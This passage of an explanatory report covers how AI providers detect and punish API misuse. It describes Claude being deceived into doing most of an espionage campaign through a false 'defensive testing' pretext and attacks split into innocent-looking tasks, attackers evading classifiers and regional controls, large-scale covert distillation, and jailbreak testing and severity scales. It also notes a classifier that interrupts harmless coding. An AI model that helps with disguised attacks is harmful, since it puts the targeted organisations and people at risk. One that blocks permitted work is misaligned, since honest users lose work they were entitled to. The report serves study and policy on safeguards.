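| Delayed answer | OpenAI holds back a suspected user's answer during extra checks | Not a listed step |
| Error | After repeated high-risk requests | When traffic passes a threshold, or on a single request if the customer has zero data retention |
| Warning | E-mail to the developer | Warnings before OpenAI restricts one end user |
| Temporary suspension | Not a listed step | Loss of the model for up to seven days |
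| Block on one end user | OpenAI cannot currently reverse it | Temporary, after a human review |
| Block on the whole organisation | If the requests continue, usually past seven days | Temporary, if the developer sends no safety identifiers |

In the biology column, the seven days are a grace period in which the developer can find and stop the person responsible. In the hacking column, they are the length of the suspension, though the developer can ask OpenAI's support staff to restore access sooner. A developer who mistook a biology warning for a suspension might wait out the seven days and then lose access to the model.

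The delay is the mildest step, because an innocent user still gets the full answer after waiting a little longer. OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading symbol during the wait.

Customers can appeal against warnings as well as closures. OpenAI asks them to use the link in the notification e-mail, or a web form if they can't open that e-mail. An appeal against a closure should include the user and organisation IDs, and OpenAI also invites any relevant details about how the customer used the service.

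### Anthropic's steps

Anthropic can steer or stop single answers. It may also warn customers whose accounts show a pattern of violations, and it closes accounts in severe cases. It doesn't specify a number of violations or a time limit like OpenAI's seven days. This keeps attackers from calculating how much misuse Anthropic will tolerate, but it also leaves honest customers unable to tell how close they are to a ban.

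According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company can ban users for repeatedly violating the Usage Policy, breaching the terms of service, or opening an account from an unsupported location. The location rule lets Anthropic remove people whose requests its other rules don't clearly forbid. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity from an account that shows signs of reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

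To appeal, a customer has to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. Anthropic warns that replies currently take longer than normal. A delay that inconveniences someone who uses Claude at home can ruin a company whose product depends on the API.

In *Urgent Help*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an online retailer says OpenAI suspended its API account without warning, gave only a generic "policy violation" as the reason, and brought the business to a standstill. In *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, a customer of Microsoft's Azure service reports losing access for its whole platform. The customer suspects the cause was medical students uploading study material with explicit anatomical terms, and says it would have expected Microsoft to reject only those requests. Neither post shows what the provider saw, so either customer may have had a serious problem it didn't know about. Even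 so, a customer can't fix a problem if the provider sends only a generic message.

### One student among 10,000

Suppose the tutoring app from the first section has 10,000 students, and one of them spends an evening asking it for help breaking into the school's grading system.

If the developer sends no safety identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation's access to the model. A seven-day suspension would also cut off the 9,999 students who did nothing wrong for that week. The developer has to search its own logs, if it kept any, for the user responsible while it tries to persuade OpenAI's support staff to lift the suspension. It can keep the app running only if it has prepared a replacement, such as a model the suspension doesn't cover.

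With identifiers, OpenAI suspends only that student, after a review and warnings, and other students are unaffected. The developer can also have OpenAI's notices sent directly to its own support team. But the developer has to attach identifiers everywhere. OpenAI warns that they don't carry over between its APIs or from one session to the next, so an app that includes them with typed questions but omits them from voice sessions is still exposed.

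In a biology case, by contrast, the student would permanently lose access to GPT-5 under that identifier if the developer had sent one, even if the questions came from a toxicology course. If the developer had not sent identifiers, it would get an error and a warning e-mail, and would usually have a week to find one student among 10,000.

The size of the app makes such an incident likely even if almost all its users are honest. If each of the 10,000 students had a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of triggering a suspension in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A developer without identifiers would then probably lose its service at least once that year.

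### Hackers who let the model do the work

Providers publish some of the cases that end in a ban. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators try to identify who was behind the activity, ban the accounts, and use what they learned to strengthen its safeguards.

Anthropic described the best-known case in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers had told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests, and had split the attack into tasks that each looked innocent. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and the group succeeded against a small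 number of targets. Claude also made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had since adopted this way of working. One group, whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. By the time Anthropic banned the group, it had taken hundreds of gigabytes of data, including more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

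In another set of cases, suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion gang stole data from a technology provider, an airline and other companies. They also stole an AI API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Those attacks would have looked to the API provider as if they came from a legitimate company. Closing that company's account would have cut off both the thieves and the company.

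Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

Google's May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar move towards using generative models on an industrial scale. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) reported in November that attackers were shifting to autonomous attacks. Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for the victims, which gives Google evidence that most AI companies lack. Google's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* can therefore cover attackers who used other companies' tools as well as Gemini.

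### A dating scam and a virus grant

Some cases looked harmless in every exchange. An app studio in China used Claude to run invented characters on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to keep chatting. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play app. It also hired real people for video calls and used other companies' models for pictures and short replies. Many of its accounts ran through reseller networks, which Anthropic often catches with general checks for fake accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other companies.

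In a harder case, someone used Claude Opus 5 to write a grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a laboratory associated with a state. The classifiers let the work through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. The account was a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and Anthropic traced its log-ins to equipment shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. In two other cases, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to redesign toxins. The classifiers had let most of that work through by design, so Anthropic banned the researchers for evading its regional limits.

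Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. These cases show people with dual-use projects routinely getting past Anthropic's access controls, though the company concludes that the cases don't show an imminent biological threat from Claude.

### Propagandists who wrote to their bosses

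OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Both groups used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT from countries where OpenAI doesn't offer it.

The Russian group worked across Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the group ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. It used ChatGPT to produce some fake leaked documents, but mostly to write progress reports for its superiors. Those reports gave OpenAI an unusually full account of the operation. The shortcut "helped get them caught", Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT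 for influence campaigns*, 2026).

The group claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated the operation's impact 5 on a six-point scale, the highest rating OpenAI has given so far. But OpenAI found that the group took credit for events it had nothing to do with, so the progress reports are poor evidence of what it achieved.

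The Iranian group invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. About a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles, which received a rating of 4. The group's batches of social media comments drew little response and received a 2. The earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, so the campaign had been publishing for over a year before the ban. The ban didn't remove what was already online, and one persona's posts were still up on the American site Daily Kos when NPR published its story.

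Refusals don't necessarily stop such people. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister, which it refused to provide. The user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the report behind that story, cites a Chinese influence operator as evidence that such people don't always rely on one model.

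### What caught cases can't show

All these reports describe people whom a provider noticed. They would miss a careful attacker who sent modest amounts of traffic and didn't use ChatGPT as a diary. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. The 832 banned hackers include only those whose accounts held enough detail for a thorough assessment.

A rise in published cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish. We can't tell from the reports how much harm the bans prevented, because nobody knows what the banned people did next.

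Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos models. Strict classifiers and limited access may have kept attackers away. Attackers may also have had little need for the strongest models, or Anthropic may have missed those who used them.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on a stronger model's outputs, is a standard way for companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes misuse when someone distills another company's model against that company's terms.

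Unlike an ordinary customer, who uses the answers directly, a distiller wants millions of them as training data for another model. Distillers often want the model's reasoning too, because a student model learns more from the reasoning than from the answer alone. Their requests are mostly about coding, data analysis or logic, which a weapons classifier won't flag, so the provider has to look for high volume, repeated prompts and groups of accounts that behave alike.

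In its September report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of covert distillation since February 2026. It gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
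| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Volume alone doesn't always reveal a distiller. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 850 per account. That is one every 100 seconds around the clock, a pace few people could sustain by typing. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or between five and six per account per day, so each account would have looked like a light user. Anthropic therefore tries to trace whole networks to the organisation behind them before it acts.

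Bans alone had a limited effect. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic has since made stolen answers less useful, for example by having Claude summarize its reasoning instead of showing it in full.

The US government has made similar accusations. On 8 September three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers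 called it one factor among several.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but that doesn't justify fake identities and stolen payment cards. Evidence that a company copied millions of answers, however, doesn't show how much of its model's ability came from them. Anthropic's figures also come from its own logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

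The main safety worry is that a copied model won't have the original's safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects. If the company that did the copying then publishes the new model's parameters, anyone Anthropic has banned can download them.

### Do blocked users just switch to open-weight models?

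Critics of API safeguards sometimes argue that they achieve little for this reason. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Anyone whom a provider blocks can get an open-weight model and run it without the provider's controls.
2. That model can do the harmful task about as well.
3. The blocked person has the skill, money and patience to switch.
4. Blocking therefore prevents almost no harm, and mostly burdens honest customers.

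The first premise is largely true. Further training can cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusals, and an attacker can rent the expensive hardware that the largest models need. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, but it helps mainly in biology.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the task. Fraud and propaganda need fluent text, and the Russian group mostly wanted help with office memos. Open-weight models have been able to write such text for years, so a ban from ChatGPT is only an inconvenience for these users.

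Advanced hacking is different because the best models can do things there that weaker ones can't. On 16 October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated a shorter lag on 3 December using general benchmark scores. His *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind.

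The two estimates are compatible because they cover different skills and were made seven weeks apart. A model can catch up in general ability before it catches up in hacking, so Epoch AI's figure is more relevant to cyberattacks. Raschka's comparison leaves out models available only to vetted users, such as Claude Mythos, so the best-equipped defenders should be more than three months ahead.

The shorter estimate of the lag would leave little time before open-weight models catch up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Open-weight models would match its hacking ability around the middle of March 2027 if the lag is six and a half months, but would have done so at the beginning of December 2026 if it is three. Real progress is less regular than this.

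The evidence on the third premise is mixed. People in the threat reports stole API keys, paid resellers and opened thousands of fake accounts to stay on commercial models, which would make little sense if a free download served them equally well. Zhipu's researchers first tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities. When its safeguards got in the way, they switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. In that case the nearest substitute was a less protected closed model, so a provider's strictest safeguards may just move misuse to its older models or to a rival's.

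However, this evidence is biased in favour of safeguards, because a provider can see the people who come back but not those who leave for an open-weight model. The threat reports can show that some attackers prefer commercial models, but not what share of attackers do.

Some people don't know which model they have moved to. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. A person banned by Anthropic could have switched to Moonshot's Kimi and kept using Claude.

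The argument's conclusion therefore holds for most fraud and propaganda but, for now, not for the most advanced hacking. Even there, safeguards only delay attackers, so their value depends on what other people do in the meantime.

### What a few months are worth

A delay helps defenders if they can use the new ability first. A software company with early access to a strong model can search its own code for flaws, fix them and send the fixes to customers before attackers have an equally good tool.

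A simple model shows when this works. Let *A* be the number of months defenders need to adapt after a new model's release, and *D* the number of months before attackers can get the same ability. Attackers then have an open opportunity for

*E* = max(0, *A* − *D*) months

The table assumes that defenders start on the day of release and that the provider's safeguards stop all misuse until an open-weight model catches up.

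| Time defenders need | No safeguards | Three-month delay | Delay of six and a half months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (a cloud service that updates itself) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months (a company with slow approval for updates) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 24 months (hospital equipment that needs replacing) | 24 | 21 | 17.5 |

The longer delay helps the company in the middle row the most. The cloud service is safe with either delay. The hospital gains some time but remains exposed for well over a year, and the benefit wouldn't last if it never replaced the equipment.

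Both assumptions are optimistic. Defenders outside the trusted access programmes may not be able to start on the day of release, especially if the classifiers block their work too. An attacker with a stolen key or a working jailbreak doesn't have to wait for the open-weight model.

A delay of a few months allows less preparation against biological weapons, since new vaccines, stockpiles and detection systems can take years. The delay still shortens the period of danger, which may matter a great deal if a single attack could kill thousands of people, but it can't replace those defences.

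Distillation could shorten *D*. If it reduced the lag in hacking from six and a half months to three, the company in the middle row would go from no exposure to three months of exposure, even if its provider's classifiers worked as well as before.

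## Testing safeguards and rating their failures

Safeguards can fail, so providers attack their own before a release and invite outsiders to do the same. The results can be hard to interpret. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed so sharply about one reported jailbreak that the company's two strongest models went offline for almost three weeks.

### Programs, paid testers and bounty hunters

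The cheapest way to test safeguards is with a program. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 400 turns to get the model's help with a short hacking task, and let it start again whenever a safeguard blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models. A program can repeat the same attacks on every new version, which helps testers notice when a change has weakened a safeguard. But it is mostly limited to attacks its makers thought of. Many of Anthropic's tasks were also very simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server.

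Outside firms also test models with their own attacks. One partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, asked Fable 5 for help with planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of the harmful requests, whether or not the partner added one of 30 published jailbreak techniques. Each request was a single message, so the result is good evidence that Fable 5 resists a casual user who copies a jailbreak from the internet, but weaker evidence that it resists someone who keeps trying.

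Other groups publish comparisons between companies. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker could jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from public red-teaming contests and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For attempts to get help with chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also counts whether a model still answers harmless requests.

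These rankings help in choosing between models, but a good result can mislead. Five days after FAR.AI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards had withstood testing, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) said that a universal jailbreak had obtained help with cyberattacks from the same model. Adam Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive.

Bug bounties pay members of the public for finding weaknesses. They attract many people with different ideas, but small expert teams are better at finding subtle weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge. Participants in the bounty for Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing.

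### What government testers changed

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test safeguards for companies that volunteer. They can draw on government expertise in intelligence and national security that private testers may lack.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access that CAISI and AISI received when they tested the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers could practise on a version of the model with no protection, then move on to versions with more safeguards. They also had internal documents on how the system worked, lists of known weaknesses, and the scores that the classifiers gave each attempt. Ordinary attackers have none of this, so most criminals may be unable to find a jailbreak that these testers found. But if the testers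 find nothing even with this access, that is much more reassuring than the same result from testers without it.

The testers found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic could patch some of them individually, but one universal jailbreak exposed a more basic fault, and the company restructured its safeguards to remove the whole class of weakness. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. These results are stronger than a pass mark because they led to changes that Anthropic's own staff had not made.

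The arrangement is voluntary, however, and most of what the public knows about the findings comes from the company that was tested. Anthropic doesn't report how many weaknesses there were or how long each took to repair.

### Why 1,000 hours is not proof

A simple model shows how much a clean bounty can establish. If testers of a given skill find a universal jailbreak once every *m* hours on average, and every hour is equally likely to bring success, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is

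*P* = e^(−1000/*m*)

If *m* is 500 hours, the testers have about a 14% chance of finding nothing. If it is 2,000 hours, the chance is 61%. The chance falls below 5% only when *m* is less than about 334 hours, so finding nothing is strong evidence only against jailbreaks that are quite easy to find. After a release, 100 attackers working ten hours a week would put in another 1,000 hours every week.

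Real testing is less informative than the formula suggests, because hours are not interchangeable. If a jailbreak takes one person 40 hours of learning how a system reacts, 200 people who try for five hours each could all fail. Testers' skill also matters. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026.

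The same institute got further with Fable 5 than the bounty hunters did. Anthropic said at launch that the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of tests. CNAS, citing the model's safety report, says the testers had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and within days had extended it to longer work in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic nevertheless maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the institute's method worked on too few kinds of task to count as universal. Even so, a reader who saw only the bounty result would have trusted the safeguards too much.

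Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely. With Fable 5, it aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect and stop an attacker before anyone uses one at scale. Testing suits this aim well because it can measure how much time and money an attack takes.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by what they get the model to do. A minor jailbreak gets it to answer a request that the classifiers should have blocked, but only one inside the safety margin that is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets it to engage in a particular dangerous behaviour, such as helping with one kind of exploit, but fails on others. A universal jailbreak works across an entire class of harmful requests.

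Organizations define a universal jailbreak differently. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on many different requests, potentially in unrelated fields such as hacking and biological weapons. Anthropic's definition requires it to work on only one class of requests. A provider that announces "no universal jailbreak" should therefore specify how many tasks a jailbreak had to work on to count as universal, as Anthropic did when it set eight target questions in its earlier classifier tests.

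### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Within days, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* cites reports that Amazon's security team told the White House about this. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. Anthropic's account mentions only Amazon's report.

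On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig believes it was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

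Export controls usually restrict what a company may send abroad, but giving a foreign national access inside the country can also count as an export. This rule is very hard to apply to an API because a request may come from a foreign employee of an American bank, a customer using the bank's app, or an unattended program. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests arrived, the company switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

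An export control was also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because even if Anthropic had been able to check users' citizenship, American criminals could have kept using the flaw that worried the government.

### What the government wanted and what Anthropic disputed

The government's letter did not explain its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). What is known about its reasons comes mainly from officials' other remarks. The administration said the jailbreak had come from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so that Fable 5 could return to general release "as soon as possible".

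The government's alarm is understandable. Anthropic itself had warned that Fable 5's hacking skills could cause serious damage without safeguards, and a credible partner reported a bypass within days of the launch. If officials had waited for a full analysis, someone hostile might have found the same method in the meantime.

Anthropic replied that the method released nothing dangerous. On the evening of the order, it said it had seen the method find only a few simple, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It complained that the government had so far offered only "verbal evidence". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts.

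Anthropic's fuller account, published on 30 June, is a little less favourable to the company because it includes the exploit code that the first statement left out. By then Anthropic had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and had given the same tasks to weaker models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the same exploit demonstration.

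This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker no uplift, but weaker evidence that the technique itself gives none. The comparison covered only easy flaws, and a method that makes a model reveal those might also make it reveal difficult ones in other software. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to check how hard anyone tried to find such abilities.

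### The return on 1 July

Negotiations took more than two weeks. Willison quoted an Axios report that the heads of Anthropic's safeguards and red-teaming groups were due to meet Commerce officials. He also noted that the article expressed doubt that anyone could build a model nobody could jailbreak. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

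The main technical change was the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement seems inconsistent with the shutdown, which CAISI's own department ordered, but it may only mean that strong safeguards can still have a weakness.

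The new classifier probably did little for security. Requests that it blocks on Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8 instead, and Anthropic had just found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. The fix made sense because it was needed to get the controls lifted, and it would be more useful if the technique could have been extended to harder targets.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

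### Any bypass, or only a harmful one?

The dispute over Amazon's report involved an underlying disagreement about the standard for releasing a model. One possible standard is that a dangerous model should stay off the market whenever someone can bypass its safeguards, while the other is that the government should intervene only if the bypass allows serious harm.

The stricter rule is faster to apply and doesn't depend on the company's opinion of its own product. An official can check in an afternoon whether a bypass works, while estimating how much harm it allows may take weeks. Minor bypasses also matter because they can lead to serious ones. US and UK government testers showed this when their automated system turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one.

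But no current model would meet this rule. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though government testers had found a universal jailbreak for it, a more serious failure than the one Anthropic says it was shown. Anthropic argues that applying the rule to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading companies. The rule would also discourage companies from looking for jailbreaks, since each discovery could force them to withdraw the product. Providers also depend on outside researchers, who may hesitate to report what they find if a routine report can shut down a model used by millions.

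Judging by harm is the better standard, provided the company isn't the only judge, but it leaves a gap between the first report and a reliable estimate of the harm. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency fill this gap with a standing process. They would take in the report, reproduce the attack, try it on other companies' models, and rate its severity before choosing a response. In order of severity, the response could be a patch, identity checks for riskier uses, or cutting off public access. In June the government went almost directly to cutting off public access.

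### Anthropic's four criteria

A standard based on harm needs a way to measure it. On 30 June Anthropic outlined one that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, and it published a fuller draft a few days later. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four criteria determine the level:

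- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different attacks or targets the same technique works on. A technique that works on one software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks.

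An assessor adds up the scores. A capability gain of 0 ends the process at CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been.

In a hypothetical case, a tester finds a way to make a model write working attacks on three common kinds of website flaw. Skilled attackers can already write such attacks by hand, but the model saves them days. The tester tells only the provider. Six weeks later, someone else posts the method online, and a year later, free tools can do the same work. The table scores each criterion from 0 to 4.

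| Criterion | Confidential report | Method posted online | Free tools catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | 3 | Not needed |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | Not needed |
| Result | 7 out of 16 | 11 out of 16 | CJS-0 |

The model behaves identically in all three columns. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers a great advantage, but one that finds it today gives them none because every scanner detects it.

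Adding the scores can understate a rare but dangerous technique. A jailbreak that gives experts devastating new abilities but is secret, narrow and hard to use might score 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 5, while a public trick that slightly helps beginners with everything could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. The first could be far worse in the hands of a hostile state. The draft partly allows for this, since assessors may raise a level (but never lower it), for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in common software or has no quick fix. One of Anthropic's examples of a CJS-4, which *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes, is a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

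The choice of baseline matters most. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score 0 for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, so the scale Anthropic drafted after the dispute would support Anthropic's position. That doesn't make the scale wrong, and Amazon is helping to write it. But each powerful new model from any company raises the baseline for the next jailbreak, so the same help to attackers gets a lower rating over time, even if total harm is growing.

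CNAS's own proposal rates a jailbreak on four criteria: universality, the danger of what it unlocks, how far it has spread, and depth, meaning whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long task by an agent. Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that fails after one reply is little help in a long cyberattack. The proposal has no separate score for ease of use.

### From a draft to an industry proposal

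Interest in rating jailbreaks has since spread beyond Anthropic's partners. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI as well as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had proposed a rating system. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria.

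Both proposals follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's draft to that system. A shared scale would have given the two sides in June common terms, though they could still have disagreed about the scores. The Forum's version was still a proposal in November. Anthropic's draft covers only hacking, so a biological jailbreak would need a separate scale.

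### Who hears about a jailbreak, and who grades it

A rating is useful only if the people who find jailbreaks report them, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers often have nowhere safe to do so. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers that people report them through the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he e-mailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

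The bounties for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons require testers to sign confidentiality agreements. Some secrecy is necessary, since a published jailbreak could help a terrorist before the provider fixes it. But Anthropic's agreement bars testers from disclosing even jailbreaks the company has fixed, unless it consents, and it is unclear whether a tester may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The provider also grades the reports by its own unpublished criteria, even though a low grade saves it money and embarrassment.

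After the June suspension, Anthropic opened a programme with looser terms for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks that could help with hacking. Anyone can submit one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding at a time agreed with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to government pressure, since Anthropic kept the stricter terms for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons, which could be at least as dangerous.

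They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once, and allow publication after a fixed period. Software security has had such a body since 1988. Gleave's organisation tests models for AI companies and might gain work from the change, but the complaint about self-grading is still sound. Parts of this system already exist. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about jailbreaks (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*), and in July university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the software clearinghouse. The clearinghouse can pass a report to a provider, but the provider still decides whether to act on it.

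## How safety work is divided inside AI companies

To act on a jailbreak report, a provider has to reproduce the attack, retrain the classifier and find out which customers have already used the jailbreak. At a large company these tasks often belong to different teams, so a safeguard can fail because one team lacks information that another has.

### The jobs and what they produce

| Job | What it produces | Who needs it next |
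|---|---|---|
| Policy writing | The usage policy and detailed definitions of a violation | Everyone who trains models, builds classifiers or reviews accounts |
| Model training | A model that refuses or answers safely | Evaluators and red-teamers |
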